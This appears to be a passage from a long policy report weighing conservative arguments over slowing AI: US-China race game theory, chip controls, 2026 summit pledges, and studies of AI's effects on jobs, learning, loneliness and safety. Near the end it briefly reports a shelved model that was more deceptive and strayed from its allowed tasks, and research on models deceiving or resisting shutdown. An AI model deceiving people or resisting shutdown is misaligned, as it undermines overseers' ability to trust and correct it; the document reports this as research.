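If the United States banned frontier AI, Chinese companies could keep building it. China could then come to lead in a technology with great military and economic power, and Americans might lose to a foreign government what they had hoped to save by being careful. This is the innovation side's strongest argument, partly because it starts from Conti's own belief that people who value their society should protect it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Trump's view that beating China is what matters most in the AI race.

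The conclusion follows only if four things are true. China must be close enough to take the lead during an American slowdown. Its government must intend to press ahead whatever the United States does. Being first must bring lasting power rather than a disaster that also harms the winner. There must also be no reliable way for either country to check that the other is keeping an agreement.

The argument also covers only part of what Conti wants to suppress. If Congress kept companion chatbots away from children, China would gain no military advantage. A ban on all chatbots would matter more, because revenue from customers helps developers train larger models, and American firms would lose their lead in revenue. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the AI revenue of China's six leading firms is about 10 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

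### Two payoff tables

Game theorists describe such a contest with a table of payoffs, in which each country chooses between restraint and racing. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is China's, and higher numbers are better.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

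If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 when each could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it fits the claim that America must keep racing.

Now suppose that racing alone pays only 2, because uncontrolled AI harms the winner too.

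| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is still the better response to a rival that races. But if China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too, so neither country would want to leave a joint slowdown once it trusted the other to stay in. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each hunt hare alone if they doubt their partners.

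If q is the chance that China holds back, then in the second table American restraint is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is therefore better when q is above one half. In the first table, restraint is also worth 3q but racing is worth 1 + 3q, so racing is better however likely China is to hold back.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that people are too quick to assume the first kind of game. In his illustration, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if one's own country rushes to superintelligence and the rival does not, 60 percent if the rival gets there first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. To turn his odds into payoffs, suppose extinction is worth 0, an American-led world 100 and a Chinese-led world v, and a joint slowdown leads to a world worth halfway between the last two. If China holds back,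 racing is worth 50 to the United States and restraint is worth 0.9 × (100 + v) ÷ 2. Restraint is better whenever v is above about 11, so even an American who thought a Chinese-led world only an eighth as good as an American-led one would prefer the joint slowdown.

With smaller risks the answer reverses. If racing carried a 5 percent chance of extinction and restraint a 1 percent chance, v would have to be above about 92 for restraint to be the better choice, and few American conservatives view the Chinese Communist Party favorably enough to put v that high. Much of the disagreement over China therefore comes from disagreement about whether engineers can control AI. Someone who accepts Miller's estimate of the danger will favor the second table over the first, which fits the view that the danger is negligible.

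A slowdown will last only if both governments believe the second table describes their situation. Carlsmith points out that a country whose leaders do not believe in the danger may race no matter what others do, and may not even want a joint slowdown. Americans usually raise this worry about Beijing, but a Chinese official who has read Trump's posts calling AI risk a hoax could have the same worry about Washington.

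### How far ahead the United States is

The American lead is largest in computing power. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI sites, but in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips and its cost at $6.4 billion. Epoch AI expects the site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, still about 12 percent of Colossus 2's present capacity.

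By Epoch AI's count, about 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The group expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of the necessary memory as China could make in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

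A lead in chips does not guarantee an equal lead in models. The best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones, although their developers have far less computing power. Many of the Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and run them. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) gives Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work.

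Their report makes a ban on American models alone look less promising. If Congress outlawed American chatbots but not Chinese ones, many customers would switch, and the country would still have most of the social effects Conti fears while also depending on a rival. To avoid this, a ban would have to cover foreign models too.

Chinese developers also depend on chips they do not make. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Other Chinese companies rent computing power in foreign data centers, where they can use Nvidia chips without importing them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

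This rule could lengthen the American lead considerably. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, the lead depends on what Washington lets Chinese companies buy and rent as well as on how fast American companies work.

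### What China wants and what leadership would bring

Xi Jinping has publicly asked for limits on AI more often than Trump has. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September 2026 while Trump resisted curbs. They differed in the same way when they met again in November, judging by Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

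American hawks are skeptical of such appeals. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, treat Chinese diplomacy on AI as part of the contest. After an earlier summit in May, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that future meetings should test China's commitments. A country that is behind has an interest in asking the country ahead to slow down, so Xi's words are weak evidence of what he would do if China were ahead.

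Beijing has similar suspicions. A social media account tied to the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). A slowdown that froze both countries where they are would leave the United States with about seven times China's computing power, so Chinese leaders might refuse one even if they feared superintelligence. They might ask for chips in return for agreeing, the concession American hawks least want to make.

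The benefits of leading depend on the kind of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is a good reason to stay ahead in cyber defense, even for people who don't believe in superintelligence. But it does not show that the United States would gain from being first to build a system its own engineers could not control. Such a system would give neither country the lead, because it would not serve its owner.

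Neither table fits the cultural harms that Conti describes. If chatbots make a people less thoughtful, the country that adopts them suffers most of the damage, and it can protect itself whatever its rival does. China's choices are therefore a poor reason for America to accept the harm.

### What the two governments wrote down in 2026

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI safety in September 2026 after a two-year halt. Economic officials met in New York before Xi's state visit and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the same time.

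After the summit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council announced the same two things in nearly identical language but called the technology AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which do not commit either country to slow down, limit or inspect anything. Berkowitz observed that it was also unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

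The November meeting in Shenzhen produced bigger claims but less in writing. According to Xinhua's Russian-language account (2026), Xi urged the two countries to prevent the risks of AI and always keep it under human control, but this was not a joint commitment. Trump said afterwards that the two sides had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

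Bessent went furthest, telling CNBC on November 20 that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. He then added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions," which is a narrower promise. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Even if both governments keep the promise, it would not slow the development of more powerful models, because it concerns who orders an attack.

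These contacts are still useful to people who want restraint. An incident channel could help prevent a panic if a model escaped or attacked something by accident. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a national security interest in safety talks even if it never trusts China, shares its best models or slows its own work. But the 2026 meetings don't prove that China would join a slowdown, because neither government has publicly committed to one.

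### A slowdown that each side could check

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used, has proposed that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown." According to Axios' *First look*, the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. Several companies in several countries would scale up slowly instead of racing in secret. They would disclose everything except their models' weights, or numerical settings, so that outsiders could check their safety work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, concedes that his audience is "probably not going to listen."

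Inspections would matter even in the first payoff table. Suppose one country secretly races and inspectors catch it with probability c. If it is caught, the other country starts racing too and both get 1. The cheater's average payoff is 4(1 − c) + c, or 4 − 3c, which is less than the 3 each country gets by keeping the agreement if c is above one third. Inspectors could be imperfect, but they would have to find the violation before it gave the cheater a lasting lead. The Soviet Union cheated for two decades on a biological weapons treaty that had no inspections.

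Satellite images already make some of the checking possible. Analysts at Epoch AI used images of moving cooling fans and, in one case, parked cars to work out when Horinger's buildings opened. They also used the cooling equipment to help estimate the site's power use. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so an agreement would also need on-site inspectors or monitoring equipment on the chips.

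Research on better training methods would be much harder to monitor. Carlsmith doubts that governments could sustain a halt for several decades, because more groups would become able to build dangerous AI, and a new leader could withdraw from the agreement. He prefers limits that apply at every stage of development and let companies proceed when they meet a safety standard. He also warns that an international body strong enough to enforce restraint everywhere could concentrate power dangerously. Conservatives who distrust federal regulators would have even more reason to distrust such a body, but two governments could inspect each other's data centers without one.

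Countries might also restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. Carlsmith finds this unstable because it would stop working once one side learned to defend itself, and because attacks on data centers could lead to war.

### Using the lead and lengthening it

The United States could also slow down for a while without any agreement by spending time on safety while remaining ahead, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." This requires no trust, but it lasts only as long as the lead. A lead of a few months would not be long enough for the 12 months of delay in Gan's example, though it might be long enough for the eight-month pause that Bostrom's model gives for a 20 percent risk.

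American companies would need a law or an agreement among themselves to slow down, because a company that slowed down alone would first fall behind its domestic rivals. Thorbecke observes that developers often name China as the reason they cannot stop, while the strongest pressure on them seems to come from one another. A national limit would relieve that pressure, and it would not put China ahead as long as the limit ended in time.

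In June 2026 the US government, acting alone, caused two of America's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). That shows officials can act quickly, but it is a poor test of whether the country can slow AI development, because withdrawing a finished model does not stop its developer from training the next one.

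Chip controls are one way to lengthen the American lead. They are also a form of suppression, and the conservatives most worried about China tend to support them. The controls rely on methods that innovation-first conservatives dislike at home: officials decide who may buy a product, require licenses in advance and try to find out who is renting computers. Hawks can reasonably answer that the Constitution protects Americans and not the Chinese military, and that a government may treat an enemy in ways it should not treat its citizens. But if they support the controls, they can no longer argue that government cannot slow AI, or that officials never know enough to try.

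The controls have to be tight to work. Under current policy, Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy with a license. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China an amount of AI computing power that it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Bessent told CNBC that China had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was probably "many years behind."

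The low orders also fit a common Chinese view, reported by Asia Times (2026), that American curbs will only push China toward self-sufficiency. If China succeeds, the United States will have lost both its lead in chips and the power to withhold them. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that this is unlikely before 2028, so restraint-minded conservatives who want to bargain from strength have perhaps two years in which American control over chips is a large advantage. They could use that time to offer Beijing a verified slowdown, with tighter controls if it refuses. So far, the United States has tightened controls without making that offer. The Commerce Department announced its new limits on remote access three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

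## What studies show about AI's harms and benefits

Conti predicts that AI will take people's work, weaken their thinking and isolate them, while innovation-first conservatives predict higher productivity, better medicine and plenty of jobs. Researchers have begun to test these predictions on existing AI. Most of the harms they have found are smaller and narrower than those Conti predicts, and several depend on how people use the AI.

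### Jobs for young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no sign of job losses from AI across the economy. They examined records from the payroll company ADP through June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. Total employment in their sample rose about 6 percent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It rose about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, ranked by an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

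Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines came mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

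Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But the divergence kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so high rates do not fully explain it.

Similar declines have happened without AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses government employment records to compare changes in employment among young and older workers. Relative to older workers, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen about 16 percent by the end of 2025. The same measure fell roughly 15 to 18 percent after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. Older workers also lost exposed jobs in those years, but they seem to have kept them during the recent decline, which came without a recession.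 An ordinary downturn therefore doesn't explain the recent decline well, but Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot attribute it to AI from their data either. In a second government source, the size of the decline depended heavily on how it was calculated.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work, compared with earlier summers. Nor did it rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the measured rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not show a significant increase either.

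These findings can all be true. Payroll studies count jobs in an occupation, while unemployment surveys count people who want a job and don't have one. A graduate who hoped to write software but now manages a shop is missing from the first count but is not unemployed. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) also found fewer workers under 30 in exposed occupations, without higher unemployment among them. It suggests this is more likely because fewer young people entered those occupations than because many moved to other ones.

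Evidence on how AI affects work is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment. It also cites a study of an online freelance marketplace, where writing jobs fell by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release.

So far the data fit Pethokoukis's expectation that there will be plenty of work better than Conti's prediction that wages will disappear. But people learn an occupation in their first jobs, so if employers keep hiring fewer 22-year-olds, they may later run short of experienced workers.

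### Learning with AI and without it

Conti says that cheating has made it pointless to assign papers. Whether students who use AI also learn less depends largely on what they ask it to do.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which high school students used one of two AI math tutors or neither. Nearly 1,000 students at a large school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions in the fall of 2023, according to PsyPost. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT. It raised grades on practice problems by 48 percent, but after the researchers took it away, its users scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. The other tutor gave teacher-designed hints instead of full solutions. It raised practice grades by 127 percent and largely avoided the later loss.

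In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three randomized experiments with 1,222 adults in all. They found that after only 10 to 15 minutes with access to an AI assistant, people did worse on their own and gave up more often. In the first experiment, some participants could ask the assistant for help with 12 fraction problems, then had to solve three more without it. They solved 57 percent of those three, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked alone throughout, and they skipped more problems.

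Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers had excluded people who could not solve three of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying answers. In the second experiment, the researchers checked everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap shrank. People who had been given AI solved 71 percent of the problems, compared with 77 percent for those without it, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who had asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as those without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not explain the difference. They also knew that wrong answers would not reduce their pay, which gave them little reason to persist.

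Access to AI helped college students learn in one trial. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had studied without it averaged 56 percent, and those who had been allowed to use it averaged about 7 points higher. A week later the advantage was about 4 points, and the AI group also wrote better essays unaided. Most users had asked AI for explanations. The few who had it write for them turned in better essays at first but had lost that advantage a week later.

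The two groups in this trial studied for the same average time, so the AI users spent the time they saved on writing reading and searching instead. Students at home can stop early. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of this in 3.2 million records spanning ten years from ALEKS, an online math program. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell 27 percent relative to graph problems. It fell 31 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. Response times on placement tests also fell, but only when the tests were unsupervised.

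Rismanchian and colleagues then examined supervised test questions that the program had assigned at random. The odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. If 70 percent of students used to answer a question correctly, about 64 percent would after such a drop. This result rests on only 6,698 answers, and the true decline could be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. Nobody assigned students to use AI, and most of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which runs ALEKS. Still, few other explanations would account for a change that affects one kind of problem and disappears under supervision.

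AI's effects on trained workers also vary. Contractor and Reyes cite research in which customer-support agents and senior patent lawyers performed better on their own after working with AI, but junior patent lawyers did not. Software developers who used AI to learn unfamiliar programming tools did substantially worse on a later test.

A famous MIT study adds little to this evidence. Researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and concluded that long-term use of AI may impair thinking. Only 18 people completed the last session. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that a reliable version would have needed about 159 participants. They also noticed that the study reports the same result in opposite directions in two places.

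None of these experiments tested moral or political judgment, which is what Conti fears people will surrender to machines. For schoolwork, they suggest a school could avoid much of the damage by choosing an AI tutor that withholds answers, but it would be harder to stop students from using an ordinary chatbot at home.

### Whether AI makes writing more alike

Conti expects chatbots to make people's writing and opinions more uniform. Some experiments support him, particularly when AI supplies the ideas. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes one by Doshi and Hauser, in which AI-generated ideas led to stories that readers judged more creative but that were more similar to each other. An earlier experiment by Padmakumar and He compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone or with one of two language models. People who used the model trained to follow instructions,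 as chatbots are, wrote less varied essays.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports an experiment on writing metaphors that separated having an idea from putting it into words. People who received ideas from AI wrote the least varied metaphors. When people thought of their own metaphors and AI only polished the wording, the results were almost as varied as those written without AI. People writing in a second language normally produced more varied metaphors than native speakers, but this difference was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas.

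Other results are less worrying. The AI users in Contractor and Reyes's trial wrote essays that were no more alike than other students' essays, although a detector attributed much more of their text to AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, in which style became simpler and more uniform while the core content stayed the same. That result fits Conti's complaint about average prose better than his fear of average opinions.

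The trend also began before chatbots. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), researchers trained software to guess an academic author's native language from papers in English. The software was less accurate on later papers, which suggests that authors' writing had become more alike. Most of the decline came around 2016, when machine translation improved sharply. The further decline after chatbots appeared was smaller and not statistically significant. Conti treats machine translation as a useful tool with a drawback, but in this study it coincided with a larger loss of variety than chatbots did.

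Researchers also disagree about how to measure similarity between texts. A common method turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues that the score depends first on text length. If AI changes the length of what people write, some of the reported similarity may come from the measurement method.

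### Loneliness and companionship

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open conversation. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. Those who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

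This result does not establish that chatbot use causes loneliness. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the average changes could have come from holidays or the season. The researchers also did not assign anyone to heavy use, so loneliness may have led people to talk longer, rather than the reverse.

Trials with a comparison group have found that companion chatbots have little effect. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports on 296 first-year students who spent two weeks texting a fellow student, talking to a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot improved students' moods but was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which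 a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with word games, and the word games were more habit-forming.

Isolated people may benefit more than students, who have classmates nearby. Fortune (2026) mentions a New York pilot program in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) also found that companion apps helped. Conservatives who want to ban such products should therefore consider who would visit the people who now use them.

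Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. About 84 percent said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Surprisingly, the two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the difference was still there two weeks after the experiment. The two-week group also met more people in person, but did not spend more time working. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked AI.

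This supports Conti's view that a useful machine can isolate people without anyone intending it. But the effect was small, and giving up AI did not significantly improve participants' moods or broader well-being. Participants also knew which group they were in, and only 442 of them answered the final survey. People who agreed to give up AI for $40 a week may have been more willing than most to look for other company.

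Evidence over longer periods is weaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had kept up heavy social use reported lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with other people. The associations were very small, and unhappy people may have turned to the chatbot because they already had little company.

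There is less evidence about minors, the group conservatives most want to protect. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, of whom about 19 percent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of these, 92 percent found it at least somewhat helpful, and 63 percent had told nobody about it. The helpfulness ratings don't show whether users got better, and parents who don't know about the conversations cannot notice when they go wrong.

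*I am here for you* (2025) found that chatbots that talk like a friend appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) calls the research on this age group uneven, and notes that trials of mental health chatbots have been short and have given little attention to safety. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) reported in June that researchers planning a longer study were still recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners to follow for 18 months. Legislators who want to restrict companion chatbots for children will probably have to decide before the results arrive.

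### Medicine, driving and productivity

AI's benefits are easiest to measure in tasks where errors can be counted, such as reading mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8 percent, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, AI cut the work of reading scans by 44 percent. The trial has not shown that AI-supported screening saves lives, which would take many more years of follow-up.

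Conti accepts that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. The best-known figures come from Waymo, which sells rides in them. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Luck is an unlikely explanation over that many miles, but Waymo chose where its cars drive and how to define a comparable human driver, so the figure may not hold on other roads. In November, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Waymo reported no injuries at the closure.

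The AI in the mammography trial and Waymo's driving system are specialized, and Miller would leave such systems legal. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what Americans would lose under the bans that he and Conti want.

Productivity gains are more relevant to Conti's proposal because many of them come from chatbots. Contractor and Reyes list experiments that found substantial gains in fields including consulting, customer support, legal work and sales. In one of the earliest, *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave short writing tasks to 453 professionals. Those with ChatGPT took about 40 percent less time, and evaluators rated their work 18 percent higher.

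AI does not always save time, even when its users believe it does. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI on projects they knew well, yet they thought it had made them faster. All these trials used models much weaker than today's. They also measured single tasks, and an employee who finishes a report early adds nothing to national income if the report waits a week for someone's approval. The trials support the innovation side's claim that AI raises output, but they do not show how much faster the economy would grow.

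### Biology, cyberattacks and model safety

If chatbots could teach amateurs to make viruses, that would be a strong reason to suppress powerful AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was likely. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks modeled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading AI models from three companies, with some of the usual safety filters turned off.

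AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Participants with AI got further in most of the intermediate steps and were somewhat more likely to succeed at growing cells. The best estimate from all the tasks combined was that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by about 40 percent, but the data are also consistent with a decrease or with more than a doubling. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

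The trial is reassuring about novices in 2025. It did not test trained biologists, who already have the manual skills the novices lacked. Developers have also released much stronger models since. So few people finished that the trial could have missed even a large benefit from AI.

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or resold access. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods, and the agency believed good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

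An agency reported a rise in these attacks, but it did not run an experiment, and nobody knows how many would have happened without AI. The rise still matters for policy. Attackers who use open models can keep their copies even if Congress bans them, so better defenses would help sooner than a ban.

Evidence about whether developers can control their most advanced models comes mainly from the developers. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2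 Astra, in November.

Innovation-first conservatives can point out that the tests worked and that a company with close rivals stopped without a government order. But the company also set the standard and decided whether the model had met it. Tests can miss faults, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### What these studies cannot settle

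Nearly all of these experiments lasted between 10 minutes and two months. Developers replace their models faster than researchers can publish, so the results describe products that many people no longer use. Newer models could reverse some of the findings. A more capable model might explain algebra better, but it might also do so much of a student's writing that the student has nothing left to practice.

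Randomized trials also compare individuals, while Conti is mostly concerned with the effects of nearly everyone using AI. If a professor stops assigning essays because half the class cheats with AI, the honest half loses the practice too. Researchers who compared the two halves afterwards would find that both write equally badly, and might conclude that AI had done no harm. Once everyone uses AI or works with people who do, no unaffected group is left to compare against.

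Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that present methods cannot determine whether AI is eroding skills across a population. Companies' records show how people use AI but not how skilled they are without it, and experiments measure unaided ability only in small groups. She proposes linking consenting users' records to independent tests of their skills, while varying whether AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. Such research could settle much of the dispute about learning within a few years. Changes in what people value, or in how much they expect of a letter from a friend, would be harder to test.

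Ordinary trials are too small to reliably detect rare harms. If none of 981 participants suffers some injury, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 330. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one user in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 participants. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users, so a harm that rare would affect about 9,000 of them. A trial that finds no average effect on loneliness is therefore compatible with the deaths that parents have described to Congress. Investigators would have to search medical records and chat logs for such cases.

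There are no past cases of the loss of control that Miller fears. Researchers can test whether today's models deceive people or resist being shut down, but they cannot run a controlled trial on the effects of building superintelligence.

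## What conservative voters want, from polls and the 2026 elections

Most Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and most think the government has done too little to regulate it. On both points they are closer to Conti than to Trump, who called AI risk a hoax. But wanting slower development or stricter rules is different from wanting to suppress AI, and the polls contain very little evidence that Republicans want to suppress it.

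### The speed of AI

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent of adults surveyed in February thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right, 2 percent thought it was too slow, and the rest were unsure. The Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on September 24–28. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of them said AI technology in the United States was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly.

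Majorities of both parties agree, but Democrats worry more, and the difference seems to have grown during 2026. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI in late May and again in July.

| Share saying AI is moving too fast | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| YouGov, July | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

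The pollsters used different samples and slightly different wording, and a national poll usually includes only a few hundred Republicans, so chance may explain part of the change. Still, the parties were nearly level a year earlier, in June 2025, when Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

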